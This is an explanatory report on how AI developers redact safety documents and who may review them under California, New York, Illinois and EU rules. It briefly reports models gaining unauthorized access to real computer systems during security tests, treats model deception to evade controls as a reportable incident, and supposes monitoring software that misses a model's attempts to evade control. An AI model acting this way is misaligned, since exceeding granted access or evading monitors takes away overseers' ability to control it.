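# Withholding AI safety information: who decides on redactions, who can review them, and how long review takes

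## AI safety documents and the reasons for withholding parts of them

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models publish documents about the dangers those models pose, including what the company tests for, what the tests found and which safeguards it relies on. Companies often remove passages before publishing. A removal is a redaction if a fuller version of the document exists. The full text, which the company keeps or shows to a regulator or reviewer, is the unredacted copy.

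Developers wrote these documents voluntarily for several years, until California made some of them compulsory with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The Act, archived in AGORA's online collection of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), puts its heaviest duties on a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with its affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. The legislature said the law was needed because, although the major developers already published safety frameworks, some reported too little, or too inconsistently, to protect the public.

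### The documents

This section covers five kinds of document. California set the deadlines below, except the one for risk reports, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set for itself.

| Document | Who writes it | Who reads it | When it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework: how the developer identifies, measures and limits severe risks | Large frontier developer | Anyone | Permanently online; yearly review; material changes published within 30 days, with a justification |
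| Model report (also "system card"; "transparency report" in California law): one model's tests, risks and safeguards | Developer | Anyone | By the day the developer releases the model |
| Risk report: how much risk all the developer's models pose together | Developer | Anyone; chosen reviewers may see the unredacted copy | Every three to six months |
| Incident report | Developer | California's Office of Emergency Services; the public, if the developer also publishes an account | Within 15 days of discovery; within 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
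| Summary of risks from internal use | Large frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services only | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |

SB 53 lists ten topics that a safety framework must cover but lets the developer decide how much detail to give. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A developer could therefore comply with a document that gives few details and so has very little to redact.

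Risk reports are newer than the other public documents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first under the current version of the company's framework, and another edition followed in August. The report covers every model the company runs, including those that only its staff use, whereas a system card describes one model at its release. It considers safeguards alongside capabilities and grades the risk of each kind of catastrophe, using terms such as "very low".

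Developers must report only a narrow class of incidents to the state. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if someone is hurt or killed. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk. The Act sets the threshold for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single event. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls also counts if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. Developers sometimes publish accounts of events that probably fall outside this definition. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* recounts that on July 30, 2026, the company reported three cases in which its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. The reports required by the Act are exempt from California's public-records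 law. From 2027, the emergency office will issue an anonymized, aggregated summary of them each year.

The internal-use summary gets the least attention but may come to matter most. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party, so a model used only by the developer's own staff doesn't need one. Anthropic's August report disclosed such a model, called Model 2, which was somewhat more capable than any the company had released and which it had no plans to release. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, summarizing reporting by Axios, describes a debate inside both companies over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If they do, the main account they must give of their strongest models will be the internal-use summary, which the public cannot read.

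### Reasons for withholding

Disputes most often involve trade secrets. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect, such as a training method. In its pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) disclosed that its training had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its written reasoning. It gave further details only to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and did not say at that point why it withheld them from the public. The safety argument relied partly on reading that reasoning, so the missing details were evidence about risk as well as part of a training method. In *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*, a person with knowledge of past dealings with the developers described the same overlap to Reuters and said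 it leads to arguments and redactions.

Developers also withhold information to protect their own systems. Anthropic's February report lists ten controls that protect model weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run the model. One control requires a second employee to approve access, and a footnote to it marks a removed passage. An attacker who knew of any exceptions to the approval rule could target them first.

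Some details are withheld because publishing them could help someone cause harm. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capability, and its checklist includes a sample test question with a response. If the test is about handling pathogens, a correct response could serve as useful instructions. In such cases, *STREAM* recommends leaving out the sensitive detail, showing it to an independent third party such as a government AI security institute, and printing that party's statement in the model report.

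National security is a reason to withhold information when governments are customers. Anthropic runs versions of Claude on classified American networks, and its February report describes their use only as varied, since a list of the tasks could expose an operation. Parts of transcripts may also be withheld to protect privacy. In a case described below, Anthropic's staff read 62 flagged conversations by outside contractors, and printing them in full might have identified the people who wrote them.

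A developer may have agreed by contract to keep a supplier's or testing firm's methods confidential. Andrea Martinez observed in a law-review post that SB 53 permits a developer to redact its own trade secrets but leaves unclear how far it may redact someone else's.

Withholding information can protect the public or the developer. Hiding a step towards a weapon protects the public, and is justified even if the passage matters a great deal to the risk assessment. When a developer hides a training method to protect its revenue, it seems fair to ask what the public loses.

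### Reasons for publishing

Readers can check whether the evidence supports a risk rating only if the argument is published along with the rating. For example, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report on AI systems that automate research. METR agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own later tests, but judged the report's evidence inadequate to establish this.

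Publication also lets others hold a developer to what it has said. In February, Anthropic rated the risk that its models would help small groups make known chemical or biological weapons as very low but not negligible. In its August report, it corrected the rating for that period to low. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test models from May 2025 to April 2026. The gap covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse. In the August report, the company also changed its threshold for novel weapons from AI that can "significantly help" an attacker to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Outsiders could see the change because the older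 wording was public. In California, the Attorney General can also seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer that breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about it, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).

Researchers and rival developers learn from the details in safety documents. McCaslin and colleagues argue that testing for dangerous capabilities is a young science that needs peer review and comparison between companies, and that full reporting helps governments avoid both too much and too little caution. Anthropic gave a similar reason for disclosing the filter failure, saying that other developers might look for the same gap in their own systems.

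### The basic difficulty

A reader cannot judge a redaction without seeing what it hides. In Anthropic's February report, one appendix consists of the heading "[Appendix redacted]" and a footnote that attributes the removal to "public safety considerations". The missing pages might describe a weakness in the company's security or a way to make a weapon. These would call for quite different reactions, but the reader cannot tell which it is. A fuller explanation would help, as long as it did not reveal the information being withheld.

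The developer can judge the passage, but it also has an interest in the outcome. Anthropic and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, are seeking trillion-dollar valuations, according to Reuters, and an alarming paragraph could cost them money. Conduct in other industries gives grounds for suspicion. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. This does not make any particular AI redaction improper, but readers cannot tell an honest redaction from a self-serving one by looking at the redacted document.

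The most important question about a redaction is whether it is material, meaning that the withheld content would affect a competent reader's judgement of the risk. Only someone who has read the withheld passage can judge whether it is material. When METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed what the public version left out, including some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and said that none of it affected the conclusions.

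In the August risk report, by contrast, Anthropic redacted one incident in full. It had also given one of its own models access to internal messages, documents and code, and had it check the draft for omissions and excessive redaction. The Next Web reports that the model's review described the incident as among the most informative about how well the company's models follow their intended values, and argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted account. Anthropic published this criticism and called it fair, but still withheld the incident. The review is weak evidence because it took 24 minutes and was written by Anthropic's own model, but without it readers would have had little reason to think that this redaction mattered more than any other.

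### Redactions, omissions and late publication

Unmarked omissions may be a more common problem than marked redactions, which at least show readers that something is missing. McCaslin and colleagues found that model reports frequently leave out basic facts about method, and that some use altered versions of published tests without clearly explaining the changes. A developer that drops an unwelcome result from a draft also leaves no sign of the omission. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi (2026) thought moderately better of the company after reading the August edition, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it", a presumption that readers of the public text cannot test.

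Some omissions are unintentional. Anthropic's February report omitted the unfiltered contractor traffic because the company had not considered those platforms a source of risk. A rule about redactions would not have helped, since there was no fuller document to compare with the report. Outsiders occasionally find a gap by asking questions. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, repeated a question that Anthropic had not addressed in its earlier report, about whether anyone had noticed unusual network traffic in the test environments before July 23.

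Documents can also reach the public late or not at all. After Anthropic reported its three break-ins, staff assembling transcripts for METR found a set that the first search had missed. These transcripts revealed a fourth incident, from January, which the company disclosed in September (Anthropic, 2026). The delay appears to have been an error, but it left the public uninformed for eight months, just as deliberate concealment would have. The internal-use summaries are never published, by design.

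### Who could decide

Five arrangements are possible, listed here from the least outside power to the most.

1. The developer decides alone. The law firm ZwillGen, advising companies on SB 53, expects their legal teams to work out what to redact, and warns that excessive redaction may undercut the disclosure.
2. An advisory reviewer reads the unredacted copy and gives an opinion that the developer may ignore. METR (2025) did this for Anthropic's pilot report and commented on the redactions.
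3. A regulator reads the full text. It can compare each passage with the reason given and press the developer in private, but the public still sees only the redacted version. California's emergency office has less than this, because the internal-use documents it receives are summaries.
4. An outside body must approve the text before it may appear. This is pre-publication review, which intelligence agencies apply to manuscripts by former employees.
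5. An office can order disclosure. Its decision is a binding opinion, which the holder of the document must obey unless a court overturns it.

Giving an outside body more power does not always increase disclosure, because a body that approves texts in advance can block a passage but may be unable to require its publication. In contracts between AI developers and their evaluators, the developer itself can hold the power of approval. One contract seen by Reuters lets a developer bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Anthropic told Reuters in October 2026 that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

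Outside review also takes time, and model reports are due by release day. McCaslin and colleagues describe developers producing these documents on aggressive commercial schedules. If a developer had to wait for an outside body's approval, either the report or the release would be late. An office that orders disclosure afterwards delays neither, but readers can't see the withheld passage until it rules.

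## Redaction rules in California, New York and Illinois

In California, New York and Illinois, the developer decides what to remove from the safety documents that state law requires it to publish. The three laws allow redactions for the same reasons and use almost the same wording to require the developer to explain them, so a developer can prepare one redacted framework for all three states. The laws differ mainly in whether anyone outside the developer has a duty, or even an opportunity, to compare the published version with the full one.

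### California's wording

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets a developer remove what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or to comply with federal or state law. If the developer removes anything, it must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow. It must keep the withheld information for five years.

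The Act does not define "necessary". On a strict reading, a developer may remove only as much as it must to safeguard the protected interest. For example, it could black out a setting in its security software but would have to leave in the sentence reporting that tests had found a weakness. On a looser reading, it could remove the whole passage because part of it qualifies for protection. The company's lawyers, not an official, choose between these readings before publication, and a court would settle the question only if the state sued.

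Even under the strict reading, the only consideration is the harm that publication could do. What readers lose is given no weight, so a developer may withhold a material passage on the same terms as a trivial one. This matters most for trade secrets, because almost any unpublished method of training or testing a model could probably qualify if the company guards it, and SB 53 provides no definition that would narrow the claim.

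A developer may also shorten its explanation of a redaction if a fuller one would reveal what it is protecting. That is sensible when the passage concerns a weapon, but it means the developer judges how much it can safely disclose about its own redaction. Anthropic's note about "public safety considerations", attached to an appendix it removed entirely, gives a reason for the redaction but almost no information about its character. A more useful note would include the subject and length of the missing passage and whether the report's conclusions depend on it. SB 53 does not specifically require any of these details.

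The rule covers only documents that a developer publishes to comply with the Act's transparency section, chiefly the safety framework and the transparency report. SB 53 does not require risk reports, which contained most of the redactions described above. Anthropic publishes them under its own framework, so the rule probably doesn't cover redactions in a risk report unless the company also uses that report to meet a duty under the Act. But SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, so if the framework promised to explain redactions in risk reports, breaking that promise would violate the Act.

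### One redaction from draft to court

Suppose a developer is about to release a model. Its staff found in testing that the software meant to detect the model's attempts to evade control misses one kind of action. A paragraph in the draft transparency report describes this gap.

The company can avoid the redaction rule by leaving the paragraph out of the report. SB 53 requires only summaries of the risk assessments and their results, so if a summary never mentioned the gap, the company would have no redaction to explain. The legal risk is that a summary reporting only the good results might violate the Act's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The Act excuses a statement made in good faith if it was reasonable under the circumstances.

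If the company instead keeps the paragraph in the report and blacks it out, its lawyers choose cybersecurity as the ground and write a short note. No outside body has to approve the choice. The company posts the report on its website by the day of release and doesn't have to send it to the state. SB 53 doesn't require the Office of Emergency Services to read transparency reports or the text behind the redactions. Nobody outside the company reads the paragraph unless the company chooses to show it to an outside evaluator.

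A reader who doubts a redaction has little recourse. The Act creates a channel for the public to report critical safety incidents, but none for complaints about withheld text. Only the Attorney General can sue for the Act's penalty. A reader can write to that office but can offer only a suspicion.

SB 53 does not list improper redaction as a violation, so the Attorney General would then need another legal basis for suing. The penalty applies to a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", and a report with unnecessary redactions is arguably not compliant. The Act doesn't entitle the Attorney General to see the withheld paragraph before suing, but the state could then request it through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. In this example, officials might not read the paragraph until the court case, months or years after the model's release.

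An employee could disclose it sooner. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may give the Attorney General information that they have reasonable cause to believe reveals a violation of the Act, and the company may not forbid this by contract or retaliate. This protection probably covers the engineer who found the gap but not the lawyer who redacted the paragraph, although California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations.

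Large developers must also let these safety staff raise concerns anonymously inside the company. The company has to give the employee who raised the concern monthly updates on its investigation and share the disclosures with officers and directors at least once a quarter. An engineer could use this route to argue that a redaction goes too far, but the company would still decide whether to change it.

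For a company just above SB 53's revenue threshold, the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The Act does not provide for a court order to publish a redacted paragraph, although the state keeps any remedies it has under other laws. The list of violations also omits the duty to retain withheld information. A company that destroyed the paragraph after a year would have broken the Act, but it is hard to see which part of the penalty clause would apply.

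The penalty clause also does not apply to a developer that trains a model above the computing threshold but earns less than $500 million. Such companies must publish reports that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described as high-level. The reports cover release dates, supported languages, intended uses and similar details, so they should contain little to redact.

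California has a different rule for the yearly incident summary from its Office of Emergency Services. The office must leave out any information that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The officials who decide what to withhold have read the incident reports and don't stand to lose money from publication.

The Act also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. Such changes could affect which companies the redaction rule applies to, but would not change what a company may remove.

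### Secrets that belong to contractors

Developers rely on outside firms to test their models, and often promise to keep those firms' methods confidential. SB 53 protects "the frontier developer's trade secrets", and it provides for redactions only in documents that a developer publishes. The text therefore supports Andrea Martinez's observation that the Act leaves it unclear whether other parties' secrets are protected. A developer could be legally required to disclose information that it has agreed by contract to keep confidential, with no clear right to redact it from a document filed with the state.

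Two provisions narrow the conflict. A developer may redact to comply with any federal or state law, and since disclosing another firm's trade secret can be unlawful, this ground should cover many of the contractor's secrets. The transparency report also only has to summarize the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, which the developer can usually do without explaining how their tests work.

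Documents filed with the state pose even less of a problem. The developer writes the internal-use summary and can leave out a contractor's methods. The Office of Emergency Services must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the filing is exempt from the public-records law. If officials share an incident report with another part of government, they must strongly consider the risk to trade secrets.

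Some confidential information is not a trade secret, and no law forbids disclosing it. For example, a testing firm might want to conceal that it worked for a particular developer. A contract with the federal government overrides SB 53 where the two strictly conflict. SB 53 has no such exception for private contracts, which suggests that a developer can't rely on an ordinary confidentiality agreement to justify a redaction. Developers can avoid this problem by writing an exception for legally required disclosures into those agreements.

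### The right of access that New York removed

New York's legislature originally passed a stricter rule. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, required a large developer to publish a "safety and security protocol", roughly equivalent to a safety framework. The developer could redact the published copy, including to protect trade secrets, and had to send that copy to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. If officials asked, it also had to give them access to the protocol with redactions "only to the extent required by federal law", so it could not withhold a trade secret from them.

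Amendments to the New York law removed this right. Governor Kathy Hochul signed them on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the whole article with a new one that takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new article does not let any official see the unredacted framework on request. Its redaction clause matches California's almost word for word, with the same grounds, the same duty to explain and the same five-year retention period.

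Other parts of the 2025 text that bore on redactions disappeared as well.

- Developers had to keep the full protocol for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. Under the flat five-year rule, a company could discard withheld text while the model was still in use.
- They had to keep records of their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. An investigator could have used these to check what a redacted passage claimed.
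- The attorney general could seek an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, for any violation of the transparency section. The new article provides only for money penalties.
- Developers could not knowingly make materially misleading omissions in their documents. The new article forbids false or misleading statements but does not mention omissions.

The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The attorney general can seek these penalties only for listed violations, such as failing to publish a compliant document. As in California, the state would have to argue that excessive redaction makes a document non-compliant.

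The public gained from the 2026 text, which requires developers to explain their redactions and publish transparency reports for individual models. The 2025 text required neither. But an explanation is hard to check without the redacted passage, and the 2025 text would have given New York's attorney general a way to check that the 2026 text does not. The loss seems greater than the gain, at least for the redactions that matter most, though the value of the attorney general's check would have depended heavily on whether officials asked for the protocols and had the expertise to understand them.

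New York's RAISE Act kept one advantage over California's SB 53. It requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each of the ten required topics, while SB 53 requires only a description of the developer's approach. A company that publishes generalities in New York may therefore break the law even if it redacts nothing, and a company that complies will have more passages it might want to redact. Staff who object have less protection in New York than in California. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) notes that the RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions.

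### What New York's new offices can do

New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banking and insurance, administers the RAISE Act through a new unit called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). The radio station WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported that Marc Gilman, the deputy director responsible for the Act, was appointed as DIGIT's first full-time hire in September 2026 and that more staff would follow. Under the Act, large frontier developers pay the office's costs, each contributing a share.

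These developers must register through DIGIT's online portal by January 1, 2027. The registration statement identifies the company, its offices, its major owners and its contacts, and contains nothing about model safety. DIGIT can penalize a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file the statement or leaving false information in it. One of the contacts must receive inquiries from DIGIT, so the office will know whom to ask about a doubtful redaction, but the Act doesn't require the company to supply the missing text in response.

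A university center will help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, the governor launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University with $55 million in donations and capital. The center will also run its own evaluations of advanced AI systems. The Act gives it no role and no right to documents, so if companies submit the published versions of their frameworks, its researchers will see the same redactions as everyone else. Its own tests may be more useful, because if the center found a dangerous capability that a developer's report did not mention, readers would have reason to question the report and its redactions.

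DIGIT may be able to obtain more by making rules. The Act authorizes it to consider further reporting requirements, including "the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office". The right to redact applies when a developer publishes a document, so DIGIT could argue that a framework sent only to the office should be unredacted. Developers could reply that the legislature deleted a right of access in March 2026 and did not intend for an agency to restore it. They could also point out that the Act exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from the state's public-records law, but not frameworks.

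DIGIT can also put pressure on companies through its annual report, which starts in January 2028. The office may include anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, and may recommend changes to the Act. It could compare how different developers explain their redactions, identify poor practice, or ask the legislature to restore the 2025 right of access. It is not allowed to publish information that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

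New York's attorney general enforces the RAISE Act and announced a dedicated AI unit on November 17, 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The unit may make lawsuits more likely because its lawyers will be responsible for this area of law. The Act gives the attorney general no right to see an unredacted framework on request. However, it preserves existing rights and remedies, so the attorney general could still use any power to demand documents that other laws give the office in an investigation.

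### Illinois and the outside auditor

According to the law firm Akerman, neither California nor New York yet has a clear mechanism for verifying that a developer follows its own safety framework. Illinois has tried to create one with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), enacted in 2026, which requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor once a year. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it is the only one of the three states' laws with this requirement. The audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

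The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety and follow generally accepted auditing standards, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the results.

An auditor could hardly judge whether a company follows its framework from the published version alone, since redactions may hide some of the procedures the auditor must check. In practice, auditors should therefore see a good deal of unpublished material, but it is less clear how much they can insist on seeing. The bill summary in *IL SB0315* (2026), from the legislation tracker LegiScan, mentions "access" requirements for the audits but doesn't specify who gets access to what. According to Latham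 & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the audit report must describe the nature of the information the auditor reviewed, so an auditor who saw only the public documents would have to disclose that.

The audit might also cover the redactions. Skadden describes it as an audit of the developer's compliance with the Act's obligations, which include the rule that a redaction must be necessary. An auditor could therefore compare the full framework with the published one and report any passage that the company had no good reason to withhold. Morrison Foerster describes a narrower audit, of compliance with the Act's framework requirements, and an auditor following that description might not review the redactions. Under the broader interpretation, Illinois, unlike California and New York, would have a paid outsider checking the redactions.

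The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. It also covers the developer's internal controls and the audit's methods, lists the people who carried out the audit, and is signed by the lead auditor. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report and a high-level summary of the findings.

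The developer also makes those redactions. The law gives developers discretion to remove what is necessary on the same grounds as in California, according to DLA Piper (2026), and they must again describe the character and justification of each removal. If an auditor concluded that a company had wrongly withheld a paragraph about a failed safeguard, the auditor would have to describe the paragraph to explain the finding, and the company could then redact that description on the same ground. It would be harder to justify removing the bare finding that a redaction was unnecessary, so readers might learn that the company had wrongly withheld something without learning what it was.

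Illinois will probably not see more of the audit report than the public does. Latham & Watkins, Skadden and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* all say that the copy sent to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security is redacted. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says more loosely that the developer provides "the audit report" to both offices. DLA Piper found no provision that gives any state body an explicit right to the unredacted report. The developer must keep the full report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward, so it should still exist if an investigator later obtains the power to demand it.

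The contractor problem is more serious for an auditor's own secrets. A California developer can summarize an outside firm's work in general terms, but an Illinois developer must publish the auditor's report, including the details of its methods. The trade-secret ground for redaction refers to the developer's secrets, so an auditor that wants to protect its testing techniques would do better to keep them out of the report than to rely on the developer to redact them.

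The audits will also come long after many redactions. A developer that publishes a redacted framework in January 2027 need not face an audit until 2028. In later years, a company that redacts a document just after an audit may wait about a year for the next one, and the public may wait up to 30 more days for the report. The company may well have replaced the model by then.

Federal policy could displace the state rules before then. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in April 2026 that the California and New York laws could conflict with an executive order from President Trump that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

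### The three laws compared

The Illinois column describes the rules for audit reports.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for redaction | Developer's trade secrets and cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with federal or state law | Same as California | Same as California |
| Duty to explain | Character and justification, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow | Same as California | Same as California |
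| Who may see the full text | No outsider by right | No outsider by right; DIGIT may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks | The auditor, who writes the report; state offices receive a redacted copy |
| Who can object | Attorney General, by suing; safety staff, by reporting a violation to the Attorney General | Attorney general, by suing; DIGIT, by asking questions or criticizing a practice in its annual report | The auditor, if the audit covers redactions |
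| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large frontier developers only | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, for large frontier developers only | Not covered here |

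## The European rules: full reports for the regulator, summaries for the public

In the European Union, developers of the most capable models send full safety documents to a regulator and publish only summaries. Officials can therefore read material withheld from the public, which none of the three American state laws guarantees. These officials have much less power over what developers publish.

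The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to assess and reduce the dangers those models pose. Roughly, these are models that match the most advanced ones and could do serious harm across the EU. The details are in a voluntary code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* presents it as a way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the rules on safety documents. Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories. A company that hasn't signed must still comply with the Act, but it has not promised to send or publish the documents described below.

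### What the AI Office receives

A chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, written by independent experts Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out what a signatory must give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of these models.

| Document | When the AI Office gets it | What the developer may remove |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Within five business days of the company's internal approval of the framework or an update | Nothing |
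| Model report | By the time the model goes on the EU market; updates within five business days of approval | Only what national security laws require it to remove |
| Serious incident report | First report 2 to 15 days after the company learns of its model's involvement, depending on the harm; final report within 60 days of resolving the incident | Only what other EU law requires it to remove |
| Detailed description of the model's design, tests and safeguards | On request | The chapter sets no rule |

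A company can send its model report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. It must still immediately send an interim version that includes its argument that the risks are acceptable. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

The national security exception applies only where a law compels the redaction, and trade secrets stay in the report. An American developer could use the exception for classified work, but not to hide a government contract that it merely prefers to keep private.

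The AI Office's copy can still be incomplete. Developers must attach reports by outside evaluators only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, so a contract between a developer and a testing firm might keep part of an evaluator's report from the regulator. The developer also writes the model report and could leave out an unwelcome result. This is harder to do because developers must provide, for each relevant test, at least five randomly chosen samples of what testers gave the model and what it produced (Samwald et al.). The AI Office can ask for more samples, and officials can compare them with the company's account of the test.

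In the earlier example, a developer's monitoring software misses one kind of action. Under the European rules, a signatory that knew of this gap would have to tell the AI Office about it, normally by the day of release, because a model report must describe the limitations of the developer's safeguards. In California, no official would have to read about it.

### When the public gets a summary

Measure 10.2 of the chapter by Samwald and colleagues requires signatories to publish summarized versions of their frameworks and model reports "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". Companies may remove "sensitive commercial information" and any material whose publication would make their safety or security measures less effective. The published summary of a model report must still include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards in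 place.

The measure doesn't specify who decides whether publication is necessary, so in practice the company decides first. It could argue that the AI Office already has the full report and that a public version would add nothing to the assessment. Others could argue that publication is necessary for almost any serious risk, because outside researchers can find mistakes in an assessment only if they can read it. The chapter's recital on interpretation gives this view some support, since signatories are to read every measure in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risks. But the measure sets no deadline, so even a company that accepts the duty could publish its summary well after releasing the model.

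A company does not have to publish a summary for a model that meets the chapter's criteria for being "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It must justify this claim in its report to the AI Office, but the public might see neither a summary nor the justification.

A summary also conceals more than a redacted original does. A summary of Anthropic's February risk report, for example, could leave out the redacted appendix without showing that it existed. Measure 10.2 does not require a company to mark, describe or explain what it removed, whereas the American state laws require an explanation for each redaction. The permitted grounds for removing information are probably wider too. "Sensitive commercial information" could include facts that damage the company but aren't trade secrets, such as a customer's complaint about a failed safeguard.

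SB 53 reduces this difference for the largest American developers, because European readers can read the documents those developers publish under the California law. A developer might well use the same text to meet both sets of rules. A European company not covered by the American laws could publish only the summary.

### Too little disclosure or too much

Much of the criticism of European disclosure rules concerns a different document, a public summary of the data used to train a model. The AI Act itself requires developers of general-purpose models to publish this summary, and the Commission issued a template for it in 2025. In *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, Margoni and King (2026) argue that the template leaves too many decisions about disclosure to the companies. They warn that the public may get documents that satisfy the rules but are useless for verification. They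 propose that companies be required to substantiate each claim of secrecy and that an authority decide on it, recording reasons that a court can review.

Their objection seems to apply more strongly to safety summaries, because the chapter provides no template for them and no procedure for contesting a removal. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) raised a related concern that companies could frustrate the Act's transparency duties for AI systems by claiming that basic functions are proprietary. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, suggests in *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency* that the standard may have weakened because the final round of talks focused on the companies the Code would cover.

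Security is one argument for publishing short summaries instead of full reports. A full model report describes how the company protects its model weights, where its safeguards fail and how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. Thieves and competitors would find this useful, and even if a detail were removed, a reader might reconstruct it from the surrounding text. Some in the industry also objected during drafting that the proposed transparency commitments went beyond what the Act requires.

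These are good reasons to keep some passages out of the summary, but they don't justify letting a company remove passages without saying so. A note that the summary omits two pages on weaknesses in monitoring would be of little help to an attacker. With it, researchers would know where to look and could ask the AI Office about something specific.

### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office could engage with developers only informally until August 2, 2026. Since then it has had three main powers, which Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes as escalating steps.

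Under *Article 91* of the Act, the European Commission may first request the documentation that a developer must keep, as well as any further information it needs to assess compliance. The developer must supply this material even if it has not signed the Code.

The Commission can then test the model or appoint experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to request access to the source code, the model weights and the infrastructure that runs the model, even if this exceeds the access the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging that would reveal what officials were doing. With this access, officials could check a claim in a model report against the model's behavior instead of relying on the company's account.

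The Commission can request changes to a model's safeguards, or restrict or withdraw the model. Developers that breach their obligations face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

The AI Office used the first power within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. One set covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

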